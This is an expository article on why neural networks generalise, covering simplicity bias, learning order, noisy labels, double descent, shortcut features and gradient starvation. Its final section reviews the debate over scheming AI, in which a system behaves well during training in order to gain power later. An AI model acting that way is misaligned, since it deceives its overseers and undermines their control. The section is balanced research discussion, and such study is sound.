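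A counting argument, which Madhow and Wang attribute to Buzaglo and others, shows why this could work. Suppose each weight can take $q$ values, including zero, and a small network with $w$ units per layer gives the right label for every input. A large network with $W$ units in each of $D$ layers can contain a copy of the small one. This requires fixing only the weights leading into the units the copy uses, about $wWD$ in total. The other weights can take any of their values, so at least a fraction $q^{-wWD}$ of all weight settings compute the right function.

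Now consider a setting that mislabels more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of new examples. Its chance of fitting $n$ random training examples is less than $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. Among all the settings that fit the training data, the expected share of such bad ones is therefore at most

$$q^{\,wWD}\,e^{-\epsilon n}$$

This becomes tiny once $n$ is well above $wWD\ln q/\epsilon$. With $W = 100$, $D = 10$, $w = 5$, $q = 3$ possible values per weight and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that threshold is about 55,000 examples. It would be 1.1 million if we had to fix all 100,000 or so weights. Here a function is simple if a network with few units can compute it.

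The argument fails for continuous weights, because the chance of drawing any exact value is zero. Madhow and Wang repair it by allowing each weight to vary slightly around the required value. They prove that a random network that fits the data has an error rate of order at most $wdWD/n$, where $d$ is the depth of the small network, ignoring logarithms and factors for the number of inputs and outputs. They also bound the error when a fixed share of the labels is wrong. For suitably deep networks, this bound is roughly $W$ times that share, so with 100 units per layer it is informative only if fewer than about 1 per cent of labels are wrong.

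Unlike explanations based on SGD, the theory can explain why networks generalise with so many different optimisers and losses. But nobody can feasibly draw a large network at random from all those that fit a dataset, and the bound gets worse as the network gets wider and deeper. A random draw also has no early or late stages, so the theory can't explain why networks learn simple functions first.

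SGD also differs from random sampling. If the theory applies, weight settings like those Liu and colleagues reached from a bad start should be rare among all the settings that fit the data, yet SGD found them reliably. SGD can also need exponentially many steps to learn a parity. A small ReLU network can compute that parity, so by Madhow and Wang's theorem a random network that fits enough examples would probably generalise.

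Das and colleagues recount that Mingard and others distinguish the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of how to make a network that already generalises do better. This softens the disagreement, because architecture may answer much of the first question, while the effects of learning rate, noise and optimiser are mainly relevant to the second.

### Changing the activation function

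If the architecture determines which functions are simple, changing the activation function should change the solutions that training finds. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by optimising activation functions for particular datasets. An inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function. An outer loop then adjusts that function to improve accuracy on held-out data, and the process repeats with new initial weights.

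Complexity here means total variation, the total amount the output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, while one that climbs from 0 to 1, drops back to 0 and climbs to 1 again scores 3.

The designed functions gave little or no improvement over ReLU in image classification. When the search started from ReLU, it produced a function very similar to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When the same networks had to output the class as a number instead (7.0 for a picture of a 7), the designed functions clearly improved accuracy. These functions were irregular, and the networks using them had higher total variation.

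Ordinary ReLU networks also did worse than decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Networks with designed activation functions did as well as the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and for some it was low.

Teney and colleagues' experiments show that training can favour simpler or more complex functions depending on the activation function. They don't show that architecture acts alone, because all these networks were trained with gradients. However, Teney and colleagues also cite earlier work on untrained networks, which found that architecture can produce a simplicity bias by itself and that ReLU is central to it. The optimiser can change the order of learning even when the architecture stays the same. In the linear network, gradient descent learns the modes one by one,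 while idealised Muon learns them together. It is plausible that architecture largely sets which functions count as simple, while the training dynamics set the order and speed at which a network reaches them.

### Functions built from useful parts

Even if SGD favours simple functions, they may not be the ones with the shortest description. SGD changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss at the current step, so it should tend to find functions made of parts that are each useful on their own. If a shorter solution lowers the loss only once every part is in place, there is no gradient leading towards it.

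Suppose one solution requires 15 yes-or-no choices, all of which must be right before the loss falls. Another requires 20, in two groups of 10, and getting either group right lowers the loss. The longer solution is much easier to find, because a blind search would have to try only up to $2 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ combinations, compared with up to $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ for the shorter one.

SGD learns the staircase functions studied by Abbe and colleagues far sooner than isolated parities, even though the parities have shorter formulas. It can learn a staircase in steps that each reduce the error. In Kunin and colleagues' analysis of modular addition, the network likewise builds its answer from separate waves, each of which reduces the error, although the rule can be written in one line.

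## What the order of learning explains about generalisation

The order of learning explains only part of generalisation, whatever mix of optimiser, starting weights and architecture produces that order. It explains rather little on tasks where a linear classifier is nearly useless, and the same preference for simple functions causes some well-known failures.

### The argument from retention

The argument of Nakkiran and colleagues has three premises and a conclusion:

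1. Early in training, the network agrees closely with a simple function, such as a linear classifier.
2. The simple function does about as well on new examples as on the training examples.
3. The network retains the simple function while it fits the rest of the training data.
4. So the final network does at least about as well on new examples as the simple function.

The first premise holds for the image tasks they tested, where complexity is measured by agreement with a linear classifier, but it fails for parities. The second premise is reasonable for linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier for two labels has only 3,073 coefficients to fit 50,000 training images, so it can memorise little.

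The third premise rests on the plateau in the performance correlation after the linear phase. If it holds, the conclusion follows from an identity, where $F$ is the network's prediction, $L$ the linear classifier's and $Y$ the true label:

$$I(F;Y) = I(L;Y) + I(F;Y\mid L) - I(L;Y\mid F)$$

The middle term on the right can't be negative. Retention means the last term is close to zero, so the network has at least about as much information about the label as the linear classifier does. But Nakkiran and colleagues measured the plateau on test images, so the third premise is already a claim about new examples. The argument traces part of the network's success to the early phase but doesn't explain why training preserves what the network learned then.

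The conclusion also gives only a lower limit, which is sometimes very low. On the first-five-against-last-five task, the best linear classifier is about 58 per cent accurate and the 18-layer residual network is over 90 per cent accurate. If errors are spread evenly over the two labels, the linear classifier's predictions carry about 0.02 bits of information about the label and the network's carry at least 0.53. Even if the network retained the linear classifier perfectly, that would account for less than a twentieth of the information in the network's predictions.

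Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that retaining a linear classifier explains only part of generalisation, and that a full account needs more complex models. Their experiment with 2-, 4- and 6-layer networks is a start, but the second premise gets weaker as the comparison model grows. Zhang and colleagues showed that convolutional networks can fit random labels, so a small network's good performance on new images needs as much explanation as a large one's. For the accuracy gained after the linear phase, the argument therefore mostly replaces the question of why a large network generalises with the question of why a smaller one does.

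### A case where fitting noise does no harm

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a simple linear model keeps a good early solution while it memorises mislabelled examples. Each input has $d$ coordinates, only two of which are nonzero. The first coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1, except in a fraction $p$ of examples, the noisy ones, where its sign is reversed. The other nonzero coordinate is a 1 at a random position, which acts as a tag for that example.

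The number of examples $n$ must be far smaller than $\sqrt d$, so that tags almost never repeat. With 100 examples and a million coordinates, the chance that at least two examples share a tag is about 0.5 per cent. A classifier can then get every training example right by memorising the label that goes with each tag and ignoring the first coordinate. On new examples, which have new tags, it would do no better than guessing.

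SGD doesn't end there. With squared error as the loss, it converges to the perfect fit nearest to its starting weights. Suppose all the weights start at zero, and let $w_1$ be the weight on the first coordinate. To fit a clean example exactly, its tag must supply the missing $1 - w_1$, and for a noisy example it must supply $1 + w_1$. The nearest perfect fit therefore minimises

$$w_1^2 + n(1-p)(1-w_1)^2 + np(1+w_1)^2$$

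and the minimum is at

$$w_1 = \frac{n}{n+1}(1-2p)$$

The table shows the result for 100 examples and $p = 0.1$. A positive tag weight points towards the label of its example.

| Weight | Value after training |
|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.792 |
| Tag of a clean example | 0.208 |
| Tag of a noisy example | 1.792 |
| Tag that never appeared in training | 0 |

The classifier gets all the training examples right, including the noisy ones, because their tags outweigh the first coordinate. A new example has an unseen tag with weight zero, so the first coordinate decides the answer. This answer is right 90 per cent of the time, which is $1-p$, the best any classifier could do on these data.

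The theorem covers other starting points too. Weights on unseen tags never change, so each must start smaller in size than $1-2p$ by some fixed margin, or it could outweigh the first coordinate. The condition on $w_1$ is much looser. If $w_1$ starts at −10 in the example, the classifier at first gets 90 per cent of new examples wrong, yet it ends with $w_1 = 0.693$ and the same 90 per cent accuracy. The theorem shows that memorising noise can be harmless, but not that learning the simple function first makes it harmless.

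It is narrow in other ways. The model is linear, and the noise in each example has its own coordinate, which new examples almost never use. Photographs, by contrast, all use the same pixels, so memorising one mislabelled cat may affect a network's answers on other cats. The model's final accuracy only equals that of the simple classifier, whereas real networks go on to do much better.

Spare capacity may play a similar role in real networks. Arpit and colleagues found that when they replaced some MNIST examples with noise, they needed a larger network to reach the best validation accuracy. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned about the digits. But they saw no such relationship with random labels on CIFAR-10, so the evidence is mixed.

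### Clean labels before wrong ones

If networks learn general patterns before exceptions, then a network trained on partly wrong labels should fit the correct ones first. Arpit and colleagues found signs of this when they replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Over the same period, the fraction of data points close to a decision boundary, their measure of complexity, rose substantially.

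This evidence is indirect, because the order was inferred from average accuracies. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tracked clean and mislabelled examples separately in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but it later memorised their wrong labels.

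They also proved that the same thing happens in a two-class linear classifier whose inputs form two clusters in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are examples. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, each example changes the weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. At the start, these gaps are all about equal in size, so if 80 per cent of the labels are right, the correctly labelled examples outweigh the others and the weights move in the right direction.

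The mislabelled examples then begin to dominate. Suppose the classifier now gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on every example. The gap is 0.1 for a clean example and 0.9 for a mislabelled one, so the clean 80 per cent have a combined pull of $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, while the mislabelled 20 per cent have $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. With so many dimensions, the classifier has enough spare directions to memorise every mislabelled example.

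This classifier stays linear throughout training. It fits the clean labels first because they agree with one another and are in the majority. The clean-first pattern is therefore weaker evidence that networks prefer simple functions than researchers often assume. It does show that networks fit shared patterns before memorising.

One practical use of this order is early stopping, which ends training before the network memorises the wrong labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) lists four studies that support this. Other methods use the order to find the wrong labels. Mislabelled examples keep a high loss for longer, so a program can train mainly on the examples whose loss falls early. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many algorithms for noisy labels depend on this idea. Liu, Razavian and colleagues note the drawback that the selected examples tend to be the easy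 ones, from which the network has the least left to learn.

Their own method keeps all the examples and adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with the network's earlier predictions. This term maintains the clean examples' influence on training and cancels much of the influence of the mislabelled ones. On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of labels flipped, it prevented the network from memorising the wrong labels while accuracy on the true classes kept rising.

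Most of these experiments used randomly flipped labels, but people don't make mistakes at random. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared random errors with those of human annotators at the same error rate, and found that networks memorise the human errors more easily. People tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images, so their errors form patterns that a network can learn. When a network trains on a real dataset, there may therefore be no clear point at which it has learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones.

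Label noise also limits the retention argument. The theorem allows a classifier to memorise noise without losing accuracy on new data, but in Arpit and colleagues' experiments validation accuracy fell as the network memorised the noise. Under heavy label noise, then, the network's answers retain only part of what it had learned. Some of what it had learned may still survive in its hidden layers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* cites earlier evidence that networks trained on noisy labels can develop useful internal features despite generalising poorly.

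### When test error falls twice

*Deep Double Descent* (2019), by Nakkiran, Kaplun and others, reports that test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single training run, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. The case for early stopping assumes that test error falls only once, while the network learns useful patterns, and then rises for good as it memorises. Double descent was clearest in large networks trained on noisy labels, and the error at the end of training was sometimes lower than at the first low point. Networks of intermediate size often showed only the fall and the rise, so early stopping remained the better choice for them.

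In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020), Heckel and Yilmaz explain the second fall as the result of learning different patterns at different speeds. In linear regression with uncorrelated features, each pattern contributes an error of

$$b(1-s)^2 + v s^2$$

where $s$ is the fraction of the pattern learned so far, $b$ is the pattern's importance and $v$ is the noise that the model picks up along with it. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, this error falls and then rises a little. Suppose there is a fast pattern with $b = 1$ and $v = 0.5$, and a much slower one with $b = 1$ and $v = 0.1$.

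| Stage of training | Error from fast pattern | Error from slow pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fast pattern two-thirds learned | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Fast pattern fully learned | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both fully learned | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Stopping training when the error first starts to rise would give an error of 1.33 instead of 0.6. Heckel and Yilmaz found that adjusting the step sizes of different layers could remove double descent in convolutional networks and make early stopping work better.

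So a network can fit noise along with a pattern it learns quickly, long before it learns a slower but valuable one. Basri and colleagues also found this when training data were dense in one region and sparse in another. Grokking is an extreme case, in which almost all the improvement on new examples comes after the network has fitted the training set.

### When the simple feature is the wrong one

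The simple function has been worth keeping in the examples so far, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which a network would do better to learn something more complex as well. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, needs four.

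Each image in one dataset joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. A network could use the digit, the vehicle or both to tell the classes apart. The researchers tested which it used by shuffling either the digits or the vehicles across the test images of both classes, so that the shuffled part no longer gave any information about the label.

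Four standard architectures gave essentially the same outputs as before when the vehicles were shuffled, but were reduced to guessing when the digits were. Yet one of these architectures reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. The digit is a shortcut feature if the network is later given images in which digits and vehicles don't go together.

Here both halves predict the label during training, so ignoring one does not reduce accuracy until the data change. Shah and colleagues also tried a case where the simple feature is a worse predictor even during training. Of the 50 input coordinates, one was a linear feature that allows only 95 per cent accuracy, and the other 49 were seven-band slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100 per cent test accuracy, but those trained with the linear feature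 present did not.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy, linear feature shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1, width 100 | 98.4% | 94.0% | 49.8% |
| Depth 1, width 300 | 99.5% | 94.8% | 49.7% |
| Depth 2, width 100 | 99.9% | 94.5% | 49.8% |
| Depth 2, width 300 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 49.8% |

The researchers had searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay for the best validation accuracy, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the result. The linear feature can classify at most about 95 per cent of the examples correctly. Given the training accuracies, the networks must have fitted most of the others in some way that didn't generalise to new data. They learned a simple function, retained it and memorised the exceptions. All the premises of the retention argument hold, but the networks still end up five points below the accuracy they could have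 achieved.

Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. In their data, one input coordinate is linear, another is a slab feature with three bands, and the rest are noise. After a few steps of SGD with large batches, the weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. One class sits at 0 in the slab feature and the other sits on either side of it, so the two class means are the same, and anything that learns from class means first will start with the linear coordinate.

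A network that relies on one feature is also easy to fool. Making the same small change to every digit-and-vehicle image ruined a network's accuracy. When the researchers searched for the most damaging change, 99.3 per cent of it fell on the digit.

These datasets have to be artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that researchers had used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. In an ordinary photograph, it is hard to separate one feature from another, let alone say which is simpler. Backgrounds and textures plausibly act as the simple features in photographs, but Shah and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis.

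Their shuffling test also measures only a network's outputs. A network may have learned about the vehicles without using them in its answers. Vasudeva and colleagues found this in a similar experiment by retraining only the last layer.

### How one feature starves another

The network doesn't learn the second feature once it has learned the first, and the usual explanation is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced. With cross-entropy loss, an example that the network already gets right hardly changes the weights, so it no longer helps the network learn the example's other features. Because the gradients from these examples shrink, mislabelled examples dominate the weight updates late in training.

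Let $m$ be the network's score in favour of the right label. The example's effect on every weight is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^m}$$

This is 0.5 when the score is 0 and 0.0067 when the score is 5, about 75 times smaller.

Suppose that every example contains a strong feature of strength 3 and a weak one of strength 1, and that the score is $m = 3a + b$, with both weights starting at zero. We train until the learning rate times the number of steps is 100. Without the strong feature, the weak one would contribute 4.57 to the score. When both are present, the total score is 6.90 but the weak feature contributes only 0.69, because the strong feature makes the loss small before the weak feature's weight can grow much.

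*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in the lazy regime with two classes, a penalty on large weights, and two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the examples that contain them. A feature's strength here depends on the data and the network's initial features, and a strong feature needn't be simple by other measures.

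In a small experiment in the same paper, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. A slight shift that opened a narrow gap between the groups was enough to make the network learn a nearly straight boundary through the gap and ignore the vertical coordinate. Longer training, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), weight decay, the Adam optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

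Starving the weaker features can also help by preventing overfitting, if the dominant feature is equally reliable in new data. So whether the bias helps or hurts depends on how the training data relate to the data the network is later used on.

### Attempted remedies

Shah and colleagues found that standard methods for making networks more robust did little on their datasets. Combining several independently trained networks helped only a little, because every network relied on the same simple feature. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, made the networks somewhat harder to fool, but they still didn't use the complex features.

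*Gradient Starvation* proposes replacing the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, called spectral decoupling. With cross-entropy and a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the squared output, the score of every training example settles where

$$\frac{1}{1+e^m} = \lambda m$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$, this is about 1.6 for every example, if the network is flexible enough. A straight boundary can't give every example the same score, because points close to it get low scores and distant ones get high scores. The network has to use the vertical coordinate as well. In the experiment with two curved groups, it did learn a curved boundary, well away from the points.

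Teney and colleagues applied their designed activation functions to images that pair a digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, this time with ten classes. An ordinary ReLU network used only the digit, so when the photograph alone predicted the label, it did no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. One designed activation function shifted the network towards the photograph, and another shifted it towards the digit. But accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous examples, and with enough training the network still came to rely mainly on the digit.

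To design the functions, the researchers needed validation images in which only the wanted feature predicted the label. Retraining the last layer on balanced data has the same requirement, so both methods work only for someone who already knows about the shortcut. Changing the optimiser doesn't require this knowledge, but the results vary. Adam reduced reliance on a strong misleading clue in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments and made no difference to the two curved groups, while Muon increased reliance on a faint clue.

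### How more data can change the chosen feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a rule for predicting which feature a network will use. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ images that they can already see. You could first send a rule for predicting the labels, then send whatever information the rule leaves out. The total number of bits is

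$$L + N c$$

where $L$ is the length of the rule and $c$ is the average number of bits still needed for each label. The idealised learner uses whichever rule makes this total smallest.

A short rule based on colour might have $L = 100$ and $c = 0.6$, and a longer one based on shape might have $L = 2{,}100$ and $c = 0.1$. The shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to send but needs 0.5 fewer bits for each label, so the totals are equal at 4,000 examples. The learner should use colour when it has fewer examples than that and shape when it has more.

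To test this, the team coloured MNIST digits and had networks classify each digit as small or large. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue. In other versions, images also carried a watermark from a set of random patterns, which the network had to memorise to predict most accurately. The team trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and noted the size at which the networks switched from using one feature to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across all versions.

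With more data, the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape. In the versions with watermarks, they later switched from shape to the watermarks, which would fail as a clue in a new setting, so the networks were most robust with an intermediate amount of data. The first switch took less data when the colour clue was noisier, as the formula predicts, and the second took more data when the set of watermarks was larger.

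The account could also explain Shah and colleagues' results, although Marty and colleagues didn't test those datasets. If digit and vehicle both predict the label perfectly, a network that has learned the digits saves no bits by also learning the vehicles, however much data there is. The 95-per-cent linear feature leaves one label in ten completely uncertain, an average of 0.1 bits per label. A slab rule therefore saves 1 bit per label when it is the only clue, but only 0.1 when the linear feature is available. It would then take about ten times as many examples for the rule to save more bits than are needed to describe it, so a dataset large enough for learning the slabs alone could easily be too small when the linear feature is present.

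The high correlation is less surprising given how Marty and colleagues measure length. They train networks on one feature at a time and add up the extra loss on new examples until the network has learned it, so a rule counts as short if a network can learn it from few examples. The experiment shows that how networks learn each feature separately predicts how they choose between features, but not that they prefer rules that are short by a measure independent of networks. Networks also switched between rules gradually, while the idealised learner switches at once, and the theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features.

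These results concern the amount of data, not the length of training. Each point on the curves is a separately trained network, so they don't show that a single network moves from colour to shape during training. More data and longer training can have similar effects, as they did for Refinetti and colleagues' single neuron, but gradient starvation might make the effects differ. Once the colour rule has made the loss on most examples small, further passes through the same data do little to make the network learn shape.

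### Simplicity in the debate about deceptive AI

Both sides have used simplicity arguments in a debate about whether training could produce an AI system that behaves well only to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers the argument that many goals would lead a system to behave well in training for strategic reasons, so training could settle on whichever of them is simplest to represent. He also considers the counterargument that such a system needs extra reasoning to work out how to behave. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that counting possible goals is misleading, because by the same logic networks should overfit: far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. They also reject the assumption that a network stores its goal in a separate place where a simpler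 one would save space. Evidence on the order of learning supports the point that training doesn't pick at random among functions that fit. The shortcut experiments show that the function it picks may not be the intended one, even when both give the same answers in training. But we can't tell from this evidence whether an honest or a deceptive system is simpler, because researchers have measured the complexity of decision boundaries, word statistics and arithmetic, and nobody has a comparable measure for a system's goals. The order also depends on the measure, the data and the optimiser, so results about linear classifiers or low frequencies give little guidance on which goals a system would learn.
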